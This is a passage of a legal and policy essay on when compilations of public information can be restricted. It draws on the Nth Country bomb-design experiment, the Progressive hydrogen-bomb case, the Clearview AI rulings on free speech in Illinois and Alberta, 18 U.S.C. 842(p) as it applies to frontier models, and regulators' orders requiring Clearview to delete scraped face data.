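Nuclear weapons are the main American exception, because the law on them also reaches private people who work from public sources. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has assembled the surviving record of a US government test of how much such people could achieve. After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, analysts worried that an unknown "Nth country" would build a bomb without help. In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to test whether a few physicists could design one without access to secrets.

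The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, and Robert Selden joined them in 1965. They had studied beta decay, solids and liquid helium. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), a heavily redacted report, describes them as typical of the physicists Livermore hired, with no training in several subjects that weapons work requires. Their task was to produce a credible design for a fission weapon with a "militarily significant" yield.

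They could read anything unclassified. Laboratory staff would run calculations and experiments for them, but only with information and techniques from the open literature. A committee supervised the project in writing so that its members' facial expressions could not give away an answer, and the members volunteered nothing. Dobson and colleagues compare the committee to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston but does not tell the tourist who asked that he is driving the wrong way.

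The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent on the final report and other paperwork. Nobody built the device, but in April 1967 the laboratory gave them the results of a hypothetical test. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the project's reports, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Dobson recalled that its yield would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

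The experiment's conditions were more favourable than people suggest when they cite it as proof that anyone with a library card can design a nuclear weapon. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, and put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had the laboratory's computers, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known. The project also did not cover the problem of obtaining nuclear material. A supporting study put the cost of a plant to produce it at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year and several hundred staff. At $20,000 a year, a generous salary, three years of a physicist's time would have cost about a thousandth as much as the plant. The National Security Archive still regards access to the material as the greatest barrier to proliferation.

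The physicists needed security clearances to work on their own ideas, because any weapon design they produced would be secret from the moment they thought of it. Someone joked that their briefing should be stamped "Unclassified-Restricted Data", but Dobson and colleagues note that it was legally Secret-Restricted Data, even though it came entirely from unclassified sources.

### The Progressive case

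The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or otherwise removed it from the category. Data can meet this definition even if it is publicly available and did not come from the government. The act forbids anyone to disclose restricted data with reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or to give an advantage to a foreign nation, and lets the government ask a court to stop the disclosure.

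The government did so in March 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He said the information was already public, and he wanted to show that official secrecy was futile. The magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The department replied that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued.

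The government argued that it could restrict public-domain information if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. The magazine answered that any diligent reader could find the material and that other countries had it or could get it.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Only five countries then had the weapon. He did not consider the article a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled people. Warren proposed mediation before a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction barring the magazine from publishing the restricted parts until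 the case was over. He believed that no American court had restrained a publication in this way before. Whether the constitutional protection of speech should have prevented the injunction is a separate question.

The ruling does not clearly reject the inference that an article is lawful to publish if all its pieces are public. Warren accepted that some of the information had appeared in "scattered public sources", and found that the article gave a more complete and accurate account than anything in print. But he also found that it contained vital concepts that were not public. A court that found every concept already in print might have decided differently. The ruling also came only from a trial judge, at a preliminary stage.

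No higher court reviewed it, because the case collapsed that September. The *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, printed a letter about the bomb's design by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government gave up after other newspapers had published the information, and *The Progressive* ran its article in November. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records that the appeal was dismissed on 1 October.

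The injunction bound the magazine and the people working with it, but not the next person to work out the design. Once others had published, there was little harm left for it to prevent. Any order against a single compiler has this weakness, and it gets worse the more of the material really is public, because a magazine that proves anyone could have assembled its article also shows that someone else probably will.

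### Three tests for a new legal object

A legislature that wants to restrict a combination of lawful pieces, but not the pieces themselves, has to decide when the law should treat the combination as a new thing with its own rules. It might ask whether the combination makes some harmful act easier, whether someone designed it for that act, or whether it contains a derived product, meaning information that no piece reveals on its own.

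Practical obscurity relies on cost, and so did Warren when he worried about shortening another country's path to the bomb. Cost here includes time and skill as well as money. What matters is how many more people will commit the act. If *n*(*c*) people would do it at a total cost of *c*, and each does harm *h*, then lowering the cost from *c*₀ to *c*₁ adds

*h* × (*n*(*c*₁) − *n*(*c*₀)).

Any saving has to be judged against the money and time the whole act takes. A free bomb design would have saved an Nth country about a thousandth of the price of its plant, so the money saved would hardly have mattered, though the time saved might have. Naming a stranger from a snapshot requires no plant, and someone who already has a face-search engine is spared almost all the money and time it would otherwise take.

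The purpose test resembles the Canadian regulators' inquiry into what Clearview was for. The derived-product test comes from the rule on classified compilations. The three give different answers for four ordinary collections of information:

| | Makes a harmful act cheaper? | Designed for that act? | Contains a derived product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone directory | Somewhat: finding a home address | No | No |
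| Face index | Greatly: naming a stranger | Disputed | Yes: facial vectors and the matches between them |
| Search engine | Yes, for a great many acts | No | Yes: an index and rankings |
| Chemistry textbook | Somewhat, for an untrained reader | No | Mostly no |

Every entry in the cost column is at least a qualified yes. A directory helps stalkers as well as friends, and a chemistry textbook teaches reactions that a poisoner could use. The cost test therefore needs a threshold, and a legislature would have to choose one without knowing how many people are deterred only by the effort.

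A test based on purpose gives answers that are easier to accept, except for the face index, where the answer depends on whether one accepts the company's description of its product or the Canadian regulators'. The test can also miss dangerous things made for good reasons. Morland wrote to inform a public debate and the Livermore physicists worked to inform their government, but a bomb design is just as useful to a hostile state whatever its author intended.

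The derived-product test best explains what changes when photographs become a face index. The index adds vectors and matches that none of the original pages contained, whereas a directory mostly repeats its entries in alphabetical order. But a search engine's index and rankings are also derived products, as is the average of any column of public data, so novelty alone can't justify a restriction.

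The rule on classified compilations avoids this problem because it applies only when a compilation reveals a new relationship that officials could have classified anyway. Privacy law could likewise restrict a compilation only when the new relationship is one it already protects, such as the link between a face and a name. Cost could then help determine how strict the restriction should be. This approach would cover the face index but not the textbook or the directory.

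In its 2014 ruling on Google, the EU's Court of Justice applied mosaic reasoning to a private company. It reasoned that the search results for a person's name form a profile that someone could otherwise have pieced together only with great difficulty, if at all. The remedy was narrow. Google can be required to remove pages from the results for that name, but it may keep them in its index and show them for other searches.

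### Telling a weapon from a library

A sceptic can object that none of these tests, alone or combined, distinguishes a weapon from a library. A good library makes almost every act easier, including harmful ones, and its catalogue reveals connections that no single book contains. The Nth Country Experiment supports this objection, since its physicists produced a credible bomb design from open literature. If the law may restrict the design, it is hard to see why it could not also restrict the books, or the training the physicists needed to understand them.

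One reply is that a library's readers have to do most of the work themselves. The physicists thought coming up with the right questions was a major part of their problem. Warren made a similar point about Morland, who had needed enough expertise to tell which information was relevant. Warren's example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Very few of the millions of people who could have seen that picture could have done the calculation. A finished design already contains the answers to the right questions and omits the failed approaches. Using a face-search engine takes even less work, since the user only has to upload a photograph.

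How much work is left to the reader is a matter of degree, and the sceptic can fairly say that courts will draw the line in different places. It also depends on the reader, since a review article that is useless to a beginner may save an expert a year of work. The distinction is hardest to apply to a system that answers questions from a large body of text, such as a frontier model, because it can select the relevant material whenever a user asks.

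Legislators can avoid some of this difficulty by naming the product they want to restrict instead of looking for a general test. The Atomic Energy Act names weapon design, Illinois names scans of face geometry, and the EU has banned the building of face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping. A librarian can tell that none of these rules restricts an ordinary library. But someone has to foresee the product. In 1979 the Federation of American Scientists, which urged mediation in the *Progressive* case, suggested that recombinant DNA might one day produce means of destruction that ought not to be published. The Atomic Energy Act would not have covered them, because its definition of restricted data covers only nuclear weapons, materials and energy.

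## Freedom of expression as a limit on restricting public data

A law that names the product it restricts, as Illinois's does with scans of face geometry, must still respect the constitutional protection of speech. Clearview has relied on the First Amendment in American courts and has made a similar argument in Alberta under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. If collecting public photographs and measuring the faces in them counts as expression, a government has to justify restricting it, however clearly its privacy law applies.

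### Clearview's argument

The argument starts from the idea that people can't say much about the world unless they are allowed to find things out first. Volokh and Bambauer (2020), two law professors, supported Clearview in *Brief of Amici First Amendment Clinic at Duke Law* when the ACLU sued the company in Illinois. They describe gathering and analysing information as "upstream" parts of speech, and rely on rulings that protect people who film the police. An Illinois law required everyone's consent to a recording, but in *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012) the Seventh Circuit refused to apply it to people who recorded officers on duty. The court reasoned that preventing a recording suppresses speech as effectively as banning its distribution. The ACLU had brought that case, and FIRE later cited it against the ACLU in Clearview's defence.

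The next step in the argument is that computing a facial vector is a kind of analysis, much like comparing two photographs by eye and taking notes. On this view, using software makes no difference, because a camera is a machine too.

Clearview also compared its search results to opinions, a comparison American courts had accepted for ordinary search engines. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma treated Google's ranking of websites as an opinion, and in 2014 a federal court in New York held that the First Amendment protected the Chinese search engine Baidu's choice of which political pages to show. A face-search engine ranks pictures by likeness. If that ranking is speech, and scraping and scanning are steps towards it, then requiring consent from everyone in the pictures restricts speech. The requirement is in effect a ban, because nobody can collect billions of releases.

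The argument is weakest where it compares Clearview's results to opinions. Baidu was choosing which political views to show, whereas Clearview sorts pictures by a similarity score and leaves its clients to decide whether two of them show the same person. It is harder to find an opinion in Clearview's results because the company itself asserts less. The argument can still hold without this comparison, since the First Amendment protects a street map even though it expresses no opinion.

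The claim about gathering information is harder to answer. ACLU (2021) replied that faceprints, its term for facial vectors, are not publicly available information, and that BIPA, the Illinois act on face scans, regulates conduct. Reporters, for example, must obey burglary laws even when breaking in would get them a story. Volokh and Bambauer point to a 2017 appeals court ruling on Wyoming statutes that raised the penalties for trespassers who collected data about land. The First Amendment does not protect trespassing, but the court held that these statutes targeted the creation of speech. BIPA resembles the Wyoming statutes more than a burglary law, because it applies only to people who obtain or hold a particular kind of information.

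### How much justification a government needs

American courts review a law more or less strictly depending on how it affects speech. A law that doesn't restrict speech needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, which almost every law has.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to many laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message. The classic case is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), about a man who burned his draft card in protest. The government must show that the law furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and burdens speech no more than that interest requires.

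Strict scrutiny usually applies when a law singles out speech for its subject or viewpoint. The government then needs a compelling interest and must choose the means that restrict speech least. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, so the court's choice of test often decides the case.

Clearview's supporters rely heavily on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Data companies such as IMS Health bought American pharmacies' records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drug makers used the resulting reports to plan sales visits. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling these records for marketing, and drug makers from using them in marketing, unless the doctor consented. Others, including researchers, could still get the data. The Supreme Court struck the law down six to three because it disfavoured one type of speech (marketing) and one group of speakers (drug makers). The dissenters considered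 the law an ordinary regulation of commerce.

In *Sorrell*, the Court said that creating and disseminating information is speech, a line that Volokh and Bambauer quote. But it left open whether prescription records were an exception, because Vermont's law failed either way. It also suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had banned nearly all sales and disclosures of the records, with only a few narrow exceptions. BIPA is closer to that kind of law because it requires a release for a face scan whether a company wants to use it to solve crimes or to market products.

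### The Illinois rulings

Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson of the Cook County Circuit Court ruled on the defence in the ACLU's case on 27 August 2021. She accepted that making faceprints involves expression and the steps that lead to it, and so receives some First Amendment protection, but she applied intermediate scrutiny. BIPA exempts some organisations, including certain financial institutions and government contractors, but according to Law Street Media, she found these exemptions did not appear to favour any viewpoint.

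Meyerson upheld the consent rule, and the digital rights group EFF quotes her reasons. She reasoned that people have little recourse once someone has compromised their biometric data, because they can't change their faces as they would a password. She found that requiring consent burdened speech no more than necessary, since it returned control to the people at risk. When Clearview objected that the rule would hurt its business model, she answered that the company had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints" without checking whether every state allowed it.

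Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman rejected the same defence in the federal class actions on 14 February 2022. She also applied intermediate scrutiny, but did so because she treated Clearview's process as a mixture of speech and conduct, as in *O'Brien*. EFF considers faceprinting protected, and would have preferred her to apply that test because Clearview's faceprints do not address a matter of public concern and the company's purposes are solely commercial.

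That reasoning is open to challenge, because newspapers are commercial too and the identity of a murder suspect can be a matter of public concern. Meyerson's point about viewpoint is stronger, though Volokh and Bambauer would say that a law aimed at one kind of information already targets content. Both judges were ruling on motions to dismiss, and the parties later agreed to settle both cases. The rulings therefore show how two trial judges reacted to the argument, but they bind no other court.

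### The Alberta ruling

The Court of King's Bench of Alberta took Clearview's argument further in *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta*, decided on 8 May 2025. The province's privacy commissioner had ordered the company to stop offering face recognition in Alberta, to stop collecting, using and disclosing images and facial vectors of people there, and to delete those it already had. Justice Colin Feasby found the commissioner's narrow reading of "publicly available" reasonable, as British Columbia's courts did with a similar provision. According to the law firm DWW, Clearview chose not to pursue a constitutional argument in British Columbia, but in Alberta it argued that if the narrow reading was right, the legislation violated its freedom of expression.

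Canadian courts first ask whether a law limits expression, which they define broadly, and then whether the government can justify the limit. McCarthy Tétrault's *Court of King's Bench of Alberta Strikes Provisions of PIPA for Unconstitutionality* (2025) explains that Feasby did not consider scraping expressive on its own, because a bot copying pictures expresses nothing. He thought scraping could be protected as part of a process that ended in conveying meaning to someone. Clearview's process qualified because its clients received information.

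Feasby drew this from *R v Sharpe* (2001), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that freedom of expression covers possessing expressive material. Sookman (2025), a lawyer whose commentary reproduces much of Feasby's judgment, quotes him calling the protection of information gathering a "logical extension" of that principle. The Court in *Sharpe* still largely upheld the ban on possessing child pornography, so the government may prohibit some activities that count as expression in Canada.

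The commissioner argued that mass surveillance conflicted with the values behind freedom of expression and so deserved no protection. Feasby rejected this, saying that the Charter protects all expressive activity short of violence. privacylawyer.ca's *Alberta's privacy law unconstitutionally violates freedom of expression* (2025) calls the commissioner's argument "dumb". Feasby also declined to presume that commercial expression has low value. Although Clearview had stopped serving Canadian clients in 2020, he found that the law still limited its expression in Alberta because the company could return.

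At the second stage, the government had to satisfy the *Oakes* test, named after a 1986 case:

- the law must have a pressing and substantial objective;
- the restriction must be rationally connected to that objective;
- it must impair the freedom no more than necessary;
- its benefits must outweigh its harms.

Clearview conceded the first two points, that giving people some control over their personal information is a pressing objective and that requiring their consent serves it. Alberta's law failed the other two because of its effect on ordinary search engines. If only magazines, books, newspapers and similar media counted as publications, Google could not index pictures of people on social media without each person's consent. Feasby saw no justification for that. In his view, someone who posts a picture without using privacy settings expects search engines to find it, and may have posted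 it for that reason.

The commissioner pointed out that website operators can opt out of Google's index but not out of Clearview's. Feasby agreed that this distinguished the two companies, but the consent requirement still applied to both. The commissioner also could not make the law constitutional by choosing not to enforce it against Google. Slaw's *Albert's Court Finds Privacy Regulation Unconstitutional* reports Feasby's holding that a law's constitutionality cannot depend on whom the commissioner decides to pursue.

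As a remedy, he deleted the words "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper" from the regulation's exception for information in a publication. Without those examples, "publication" took what he considered its ordinary meaning, "something that has been intentionally made public", so the exception now covered a picture posted without privacy settings. This is much looser than the EU's standard, under which leaving a profile open by default does not show an intention to publish. But the law firm Blakes notes that the ruling left in place Alberta's condition about who provided the information, so the exception may not cover the other people in a party photograph that a guest uploaded.

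The court still upheld the order against Clearview. The judge said that Alberta's statute requires an organisation to have a reasonable purpose as well as consent or an exception. He upheld the commissioner's finding, taken from the regulators' joint report, that mass identification and surveillance by a private company was not a reasonable purpose. As privacylawyer.ca points out, the court could have upheld the order on that basis without reaching the Charter question.

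In late August 2026, the commissioner's office (OIPC of Alberta) listed an appeal for 9 October 2026 in its *Judicial Reviews*. No judgment has been found. The Court of Appeal could restore the deleted words, or it could agree about the Charter but define the exception differently.

### Restricting a source or restricting a purpose

Feasby's main objection was that the exception depended on the source of information and ignored how it was used. A rule based on purpose can allow the search index and forbid the face index. DWW concludes that legislation should move to rules based on purpose.

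The Illinois act restricts neither, because it regulates the scan itself. The three kinds of rule give different results for three uses of social media pages:

| | Alberta's original list of sources | Reasonable-purpose rule | Illinois rule on face scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing pages for ordinary search | Consent needed | Probably allowed | Not covered unless it scans faces |
| Building a face index | Consent needed | Clearview's was not allowed | Consent needed |
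| Training a chatbot on the text | Consent needed | Aim accepted, early methods rejected | Not covered |

The entry on chatbots comes from an investigation of OpenAI by the same four Canadian privacy offices that had investigated Clearview. OIPC of Alberta's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026 IR 01* (2026) records that the offices accepted developing ChatGPT as a legitimate need but found the loss of privacy in training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 out of proportion to the benefits. The training data contained significant amounts of personal information, including medical details and information about children, and OpenAI had not screened out social media sites. The company later adopted measures that reduced the privacy risks, which the regulators took as proof that it could have used a less invasive method at comparable cost. In assessing OpenAI's purpose, the regulators thus largely examined its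 method, which makes the rule more useful against careless builders but harder to predict.

Predictability matters when the law regulates expression. A company can check a list of sources before scraping, but it may learn that its purpose was unreasonable only after a regulator describes that purpose in terms the company would never have used. Feasby noted that the inquiry is specific to each organisation, so a finding against Clearview doesn't threaten the rest of the internet. But a case-by-case inquiry also leaves much to the commissioner's judgement, which was part of Feasby's complaint about the consent rule. Clearview had asked him to strike down only the consent provisions and the list of sources, so he did not have to decide whether the purpose rule was a justified limit on expression.

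The preference for rules based on purpose also fits American law badly. Vermont's statute in *Sorrell* was such a rule because it let researchers use prescription records but stopped drug makers from using them for marketing. The Supreme Court struck it down for that selectivity. BIPA did better in Illinois partly because it applies regardless of what the user wants to say. A legislature that follows the Alberta judgment closely could therefore write a law that an American court would review more strictly than the one it replaced. A purpose rule is safer in the United States when the purpose is a crime or some other harm separate from the message, such as stalking.

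The ruling has not settled how Alberta treats public text used to train AI, either. Scassa, in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, thought it entirely possible that Feasby would allow scraping for AI training, given how widely people use the resulting tools. Blakes expected the condition about who provided the information to be an obstacle. A year after the ruling, the OIPC of Alberta announced in *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, the consent that Alberta's law requires for scraped data.

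### From photographs to instructions and software

Facial vectors have little use except recognising people. Instructions and software are more obviously expressive, and they can also be more dangerous. In the *Progressive* case, a judge blocked an article about the hydrogen bomb before publication. An order or licensing scheme that stops publication in advance is called a prior restraint, and American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of penalties after publication.

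The leading case on software began when Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to post its source code online. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held by two votes to one that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate review by a court.

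*Bernstein* is weak authority for the rule that code is speech, though it is often cited for it. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion the same year it was issued so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The original panel had also declined to decide whether the rule covered object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. The order only had to survive intermediate scrutiny because it targeted what the program did rather than what it told a reader.

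Congress took a different approach to weapons instructions in a 1999 statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p). It is a crime under the statute to teach someone how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information about doing so, if the speaker intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular person receiving it intends to use it that way. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison.

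This offence applies whether or not the information is public. Someone who photocopies a page on explosives from a library book and gives it to a friend, knowing that the friend plans an attack, commits it, but the librarian who lent the book to an unknown reader does not. Because the offence depends on the speaker's state of mind, courts don't have to distinguish dangerous texts from harmless ones, which is difficult under any general test for compilations. However, the statute doesn't cover a publisher who is merely indifferent, and intent can be hard to prove. Prosecutors charged the animal rights activist Rodney Coronado over a 2003 talk in which he had explained how he made an incendiary device. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and he later pleaded guilty.

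The statute's knowledge requirement leaves a large gap for frontier models. If a hundred million people use a model and one in a million of them wants to build a bomb, the developer can be nearly certain that about a hundred such users exist without knowing who any of them is, but the statute requires knowledge about a particular recipient. A developer might meet that requirement if its employees let the model keep helping a user after reading a conversation in which that user announced an attack. Publishing a model's weights would rarely meet it, since the developer usually knows nothing about the people who download them.

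Whether the First Amendment protects weights is unsettled. One argument for protection is that researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work. Another is that a licence requirement would resemble the one in *Bernstein*. Volokh and Bambauer's argument about process would also apply, because a model's answers convey information and the developer makes those answers possible by training the model. Feasby's reasoning also supports protection, at least at the first stage of a Canadian case.

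One argument against treating weights as speech is that nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. This makes weights closer to object code than to Bernstein's program, and the ruling on DVDs suggests that a government could regulate what they do even if publishing them is partly speech. That reasoning would support a law requiring protection against theft, for example, more than a law forbidding model output on certain subjects, because the second law restricts content. A content restriction might still survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations.

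A model's outputs also raise the question of whose speech they are. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, by the mother of a boy who had killed himself. The judge was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive information. The case moved towards settlement before an appeals court addressed the point. The users' right may be the better argument for protection, because it doesn't depend on finding an author's intention behind each answer. The argument is weaker when a user wants the answer to commit a crime, and section 842(p) already applies to a person who knowingly supplies instructions to such a user.

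The First Amendment binds the government, so a company may choose to remove chemistry papers from its training data or refuse to answer a question about nerve agents. A statute that orders the company to do either raises a constitutional difficulty.

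## Orders to delete scraped data

Most of the regulators that ruled against Clearview issued a deletion order, a binding instruction to erase specified data. Such an order is much harder to carry out than a fine, because someone has to work out which of billions of photographs it covers.

### What an order can cover

Clearview stores images, facial vectors and accompanying information such as links in separate databases, so an order can cover some of these records but not others. If the company erased only the vectors, it could compute them again from the images. If it erased only the images, a search could still match the vectors and give the client a link to the original page. If it erased both but kept the links, it could use them to collect the same images again. A complete order covers all three kinds of record and forbids future collection.

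The Canadian orders come close to this. *Order P2021-12* (2021), from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, and *Order P21-08*, from the Information & Privacy Commissioner for BC, both cover "images and biometric facial arrays" (vectors) and require Clearview to stop collecting them. Neither mentions links. The Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2021) also ordered the company to stop building files on people, and it counted each image, with its vector and accompanying information, as a file. European orders usually refer to personal data, which includes the links. The three Canadian orders do not cover the algorithm that computes the vectors.

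| Authority | Date | Main legal basis | What Clearview had to delete | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | October 2021 | Privacy Act 1988: sensitive information collected without consent | Images and vectors of people in Australia, within 90 days | None |
| Alberta | 7 December 2021 | Personal Information Protection Act: no consent, unreasonable purpose | Images and vectors collected from individuals in Alberta | None |
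| British Columbia | 14 December 2021 | Personal Information Protection Act: no consent, unreasonable purpose | Images and vectors collected without consent from individuals in the province, using "best efforts" | None |
| Quebec | 14 December 2021 | Private-sector privacy act: no consent, no serious and legitimate interest | Images and vectors obtained without consent through business in Quebec, within 90 days | None |
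| Italy | February 2022 | GDPR, including Articles 6 and 9 | Data of people in Italy, including biometric data | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | UK GDPR, including Articles 6 and 9 | Personal data of UK residents | About £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | GDPR, including Articles 6 and 9 | Data of people in Greece | €20 million |
| France | 17 October 2022 | GDPR Articles 6, 12, 15, 17 and 31 | Data of people in France, within two months | €20 million, then €5.2 million for non-compliance |
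| Austria | May 2023 | GDPR, including Articles 6 and 9 | One complainant's data | None |
| Netherlands | Announced September 2024 | GDPR, including Articles 6 and 9 | Data of people in the Netherlands, in effect, since keeping it was part of the violation | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the violations continued |

The four EU fines in the table total €90.5 million, excluding any penalties for noncompliance. Orders can be narrow. The Austrian decision found the processing unlawful but protected only the person who had complained.

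Almost every other order covers the people of one country or province. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with the data protection authority of the country where that office is, which can act for the whole bloc. Clearview has no EU office, so each national authority acts for its own territory. Each has in effect told the company to find the people from that territory and delete their data.

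### Finding one country's faces

In May 2021 Clearview told the Canadian regulators that it could not determine from photographs alone whether people were in Canada when photographed, or were Canadian citizens or residents. It wrote that deleting Canadians' data was therefore "impossible to execute", even if the law required it. To find the Canadians, the company would have to classify everyone in the database.

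The regulators knew that Clearview had already sorted photographs by place. In May 2020, while defending a lawsuit in Illinois, Clearview told a federal court that it had blocked its clients from searching any photograph geolocated in the state. It had also set up what it called a "geofence", so that it would no longer compute vectors from images with Illinois metadata, images on servers with Illinois IP addresses, or images from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. If a client uploaded a picture with Illinois metadata, the system would not run the search.

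Alberta's commissioner, Jill Clayton, asked why Clearview could not do the same for Alberta. Clearview replied that these measures were a "very imperfect proxy" for finding people from Illinois, because metadata shows at most where a picture was taken. The measures would count a tourist photographed in Chicago as an Illinois resident but miss a Chicagoan photographed on holiday in Mexico. Clayton answered that she could order such measures for Alberta even if they were very imperfect. British Columbia's commissioner, Michael McEvoy, said that for Clearview this was "not a question of cannot but rather will not".

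Quebec's commission went further and held that Clearview could not benefit from the difficulty. It found it incongruous, to say the least, for a company to keep and sell illegally obtained information because it could no longer tell which information that was. In the commission's view, Clearview should have checked that its methods were lawful before it started collecting, and any inability to identify the information was its own doing.

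McEvoy concluded that Clearview could "severely limit if not eliminate" its use of British Columbians' information. The evidence better supports limiting that use than eliminating it. Clearview estimated that only about 2% of its images included a location. If the same share holds for one country's residents, a search by location data alone would miss about 98% of their pictures. Website addresses, captions and server locations would find more, and Quebec's commission suggested using this information to identify the images its order covered. But Clearview gave the regulators no figures on how many images this information would identify, only the assertion that it "simply cannot be done".

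### What "best efforts" requires

British Columbia's order requires Clearview only to make "best efforts" both to stop collecting images and vectors from individuals in the province without their consent and to delete those it has. Clearview had used the same phrase during the investigation, when it offered to try "on a best efforts and without prejudice basis" to limit the collection and distribution of images it could identify as Canadian, if the regulators would suspend the investigation and not publish their report.

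Clearview argued that the best-efforts wording in the binding order was too imprecise to enforce. It objected that the order did not say the Illinois measures would be enough, and that it referred to "individuals" in British Columbia rather than "residents". The Court of Appeal for British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2026. It said that privacy regulators routinely make best-efforts orders, which let them fit the remedy to the organisation and the problem, and that the Supreme Court of Canada had endorsed the same wording in a constitutional case. Clearview had also never explained why it could not repeat the Illinois measures. The court thought it reasonable to require the company to talk to the commissioner and satisfy him about what it could do.

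Clearview made its impossibility argument in Alberta too, according to *BC Court of Appeal affirms extraterritorial reach of BC privacy law*, a law firm commentary by Thompson and Macklin (2026). The court there also refused to quash the order. The Quebec order has not been tested in the same way. An Ontario Bar Association commentary on the later British Columbia ruling lists only a confidentiality decision from the Quebec court, and nothing yet on the order itself.

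Carters' *B.C. Court of Appeal Upholds Privacy Order Against Clearview AI* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the ruling as allowing flexibility but requiring meaningful compliance. Deciding what counts as meaningful is difficult. McEvoy expected Clearview "at the very least" to adopt the Illinois safeguards, and Clayton told it to take similar good-faith steps. But in Illinois the company blocked searches of existing photographs without deleting them. If those measures are the standard for complying with a deletion order, a company may be able to comply without deleting the data.

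### The arithmetic of deleting a country

Suppose a database holds 50 billion images, and 0.5% of them, or 250 million, show residents of one country. The company builds a classifier that uses captions, links, language and location data to predict where each person lives. It flags 90% of the residents' images and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's.

- Correctly deleted: 250 million × 0.90 = 225 million
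- Missed: 250 million × 0.10 = 25 million
- Wrongly deleted: 49.75 billion × 0.01 = 497.5 million

About seven in ten of the deleted images would show people who live somewhere else, even though the classifier seems accurate. Non-residents' images outnumber residents' by 199 to one, so a 1% error rate among them produces more wrong deletions than there are residents' images to find. To bring wrong deletions down to the number of correct ones, the company would have to cut that error rate to about 0.45% without missing more residents.

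The wrong deletions matter less than they may seem to. The people in those pictures did not agree to be in the database either, and most would presumably not object to being removed. The harm falls on Clearview and on clients in other countries, who might lose a picture that would have identified a suspect. Right and wrong deletions together come to about 1.4% of the database.

For the residents, the missed images matter more, because one remaining photograph may be enough to identify someone. If a resident has seven photographs in the database and the classifier misses each with an independent probability of 0.1, the chance that it catches all seven is 0.9^7, or about 48%. So the company could delete 90% of the residents' images and still leave more than half of the residents with seven photographs searchable. In practice the errors would be correlated, because pictures from one profile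 would tend to be caught or missed together.

Clearview could delete more of the pictures by using its own search engine. Once the classifier had linked one picture of a woman to the country, a face search could find her other pictures, wherever they came from, so that they could be deleted too. But this would subject people to the same face recognition that deletion is meant to prevent. The classifier raises a similar objection because it guesses where everyone in the database lives. A regulator that wants Clearview to make these guesses would need to require the company to use them only for deletion and then destroy them.

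### The next crawl

Even if the company deleted every photograph it was ordered to, a crawler that kept running would copy them again, because deleting a photograph also deletes the company's record of having held it. Orders that forbid future collection are meant to prevent this. But to comply, the company has to run its classifier on every picture it finds, which means obtaining and examining each one before deciding whether to keep it.

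The Court of Appeal for British Columbia found that Clearview continued to acquire facial data from people in the province after it withdrew from Canada and stopped marketing its services there in July 2020. Closing accounts could end sales in a province but not the collection, because Clearview's scrapers gathered data regardless of where people lived.

A company has to keep some record of a deleted photograph to avoid collecting it again. It could list the web address where it found the photograph, but the same picture may later appear at another address. It could keep a digital fingerprint of the image file, but an ordinary fingerprint changes when someone crops or resizes the picture. Neither record helps the company recognize a new photograph of the same person. For that, it could keep a facial vector, which its system can compare with the vector of every incoming face to reject close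 matches.

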